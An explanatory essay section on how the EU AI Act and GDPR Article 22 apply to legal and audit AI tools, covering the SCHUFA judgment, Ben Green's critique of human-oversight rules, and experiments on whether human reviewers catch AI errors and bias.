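### A law firm's citation checker

A lawyer who runs a citation checker on a brief is working for a party, not for the court. The Commission therefore puts tools for parties and their lawyers outside point 8(a), so Article 14 does not apply to those tools. A European firm's duty to read the cases it cites must therefore come mainly from professional and procedural rules, as it does in the United States.

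The same software could be high-risk if its provider sold it to courts. The draft generally excludes search, which includes checking whether a case exists. But judging whether an opinion supports an argument means interpreting the law, so a version that did this for judges would probably be covered.

The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Excluding use by courts in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes that use. This is stricter than the treatment of disclaimers in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where warnings to the user helped the company win.

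A court may also take on a provider's duties if it changes a tool's purpose. For example, if its staff set up a general chatbot to assess the arguments in briefs, the court could turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. It would then be responsible for much more than choosing a competent overseer.

### A consumer's contract checker

Annex III has no entry for checking consumer contracts, and the Commission describes the list as exhaustive. A tool like ContractNerd would therefore not be high-risk when a tenant uses it on a lease. The tenant would also not be a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

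The position could change if a dispute-resolution body used the same tool to help decide a case about the lease. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61* reproduces the Act's explanation of point 8(a), which includes AI systems that such bodies use to interpret facts and apply the law. It is less clear whether the court category covers the search tool of a consumer authority like Poland's UOKiK. UOKiK rules on whether clauses are abusive, but it is an administrative body, so its tool is probably outside the category.

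Lombardi (2026), in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, writes that the Act categorises AI-based contract tools as high-risk, which is too broad. Lombardi later narrows the claim to systems that determine eligibility, prices or terms for essential private services, but cites point 6 of Annex III, which is about law enforcement. The relevant entries are in point 5, which covers assessing people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

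A bank's software for deciding who is creditworthy is high-risk, but software that drafts a gym contract and a consumer's tool for finding unfair terms in a loan agreement are not. Lombardi's article is mainly about companies that use AI to write and personalise contracts, so it is poor support for any claim about tools that check contracts.

AI-writing detectors may be more likely than contract checkers to count as high-risk. Annex III includes systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests, and a detector that a university runs on exam essays could fit that description. It is less clear whether an essay written at home over two weeks counts as a test.

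### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. The article allows exceptions, all with safeguards, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed to by the person.

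An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

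The court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left unable to find out how the score worked, because the lender might not know and SCHUFA would not have to say.

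The reasoning could extend to some audit tools. If a European university punished nearly every student whose essay scored above a detector's threshold, the score might count as the decision even though a lecturer signed the letter. The reasoning is less likely to apply to a citation checker, because it assesses references rather than people.

It may be difficult to prove that someone relies heavily on a tool. In the Stanford experiment, students caught more than half of the Default Assistant's 106 mistakes, which implies that they followed between 86% and 93% of its recommendations. About 93% of the recommendations were right, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would have followed about as many. An overall rate of agreement therefore shows little about reliance unless someone also measures what reviewers do when the tool is wrong.

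### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known argument that rules like Article 14 can do harm. Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He first argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and often follow bad advice or override good advice.

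Green then argues that the rules legitimise faulty systems without correcting them. An agency can defend a tool with known flaws by saying that a person makes the final decision. If that person misses a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame them, although the agency and the vendor chose the tool and the working conditions. Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research centre ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

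Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A court that wanted a default-judgment assistant would need evidence of how well staff decide with the tool, as well as how accurate the tool is. Gathering this evidence need not be expensive. The gift cards for the 66 students in the Stanford experiment cost $6,600, although the researchers' time would cost far more. A test on the court's own staff would be more convincing than one on students.

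The main difficulty with Green's proposal is that the existing process rarely has to meet the same standard. The Los Angeles court was already granting fatally defective requests without AI. If a tool has to wait years for approval, debtors remain exposed to the present system's errors in the meantime. The agency's evidence should therefore include how many mistakes its staff make without the tool, and requiring this might sometimes speed up adoption.

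The AI Act already requires some of what Green wants. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess them before sale and state their accuracy in the instructions. But that figure describes the system alone, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to publish how often overseers catch the system's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the state of research on automation bias, which could partly fill this gap.

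### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

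The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but still reflected the participants' own biases. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

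This is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to correct a biased system, since these were professionals making familiar kinds of decisions. But discrimination is especially hard to notice. A recommendation to reject one woman may look reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. A clerk, by contrast, can see from a single file that a debt is too old. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well people would catch ordinary errors in a citation or a debt case.

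Different faults seem to need different overseers. The clerk can check the date in the file, but someone with access to all the results has to look for patterns. The Stanford researchers did this by changing the defendants' names and comparing the tool's accuracy. Giving the clerk more authority or a better stop button would not have produced that information.

### Can better conditions make oversight work?

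Defenders of human oversight can reply that the failures come from poor conditions. People might do much better with real authority to overrule the tool, enough time, suitable training and regular measurement of their performance. Some evidence supports this argument, and Article 26 reflects part of it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, while a lawyer checking an unfamiliar citation usually lacks comparable information until they open the case.

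The law students in the Stanford experiment, who had training, enough time and complete freedom to disagree with the tool, also caught most of its mistakes. But both groups had the same training and time, so the experiment does not show how much each of these helped.

Authority to override a tool may achieve little if overriding takes longer than agreeing, as it did for some people who checked emissions figures in a study by Beck and colleagues. A court could reduce this problem by requiring reviewers to give a short reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

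Nobody appears to have tested authority, time, training and measurement together over months of real work. Measurement may be the easiest to add. A court could put files with a known wrong recommendation into the normal queue, as airport security does when it shows screeners fake images of weapons. At four minutes per case, a full-time reviewer sees about 100 files a day. If one in 50 were a test, the reviewer would see about 40 tests in four weeks. A reviewer who caught only 20 would have a true detection rate of roughly 35% to 65%, which is enough to show that they need more time or help.

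The court would have to remove the test files before anyone entered a judgment. Reviewers might become more careful simply because they knew about the files, which a court would welcome. Poor results should count against the tool and the workload as well as the reviewer, because replacing one reviewer will not solve the problem if most of the staff miss the same planted error.
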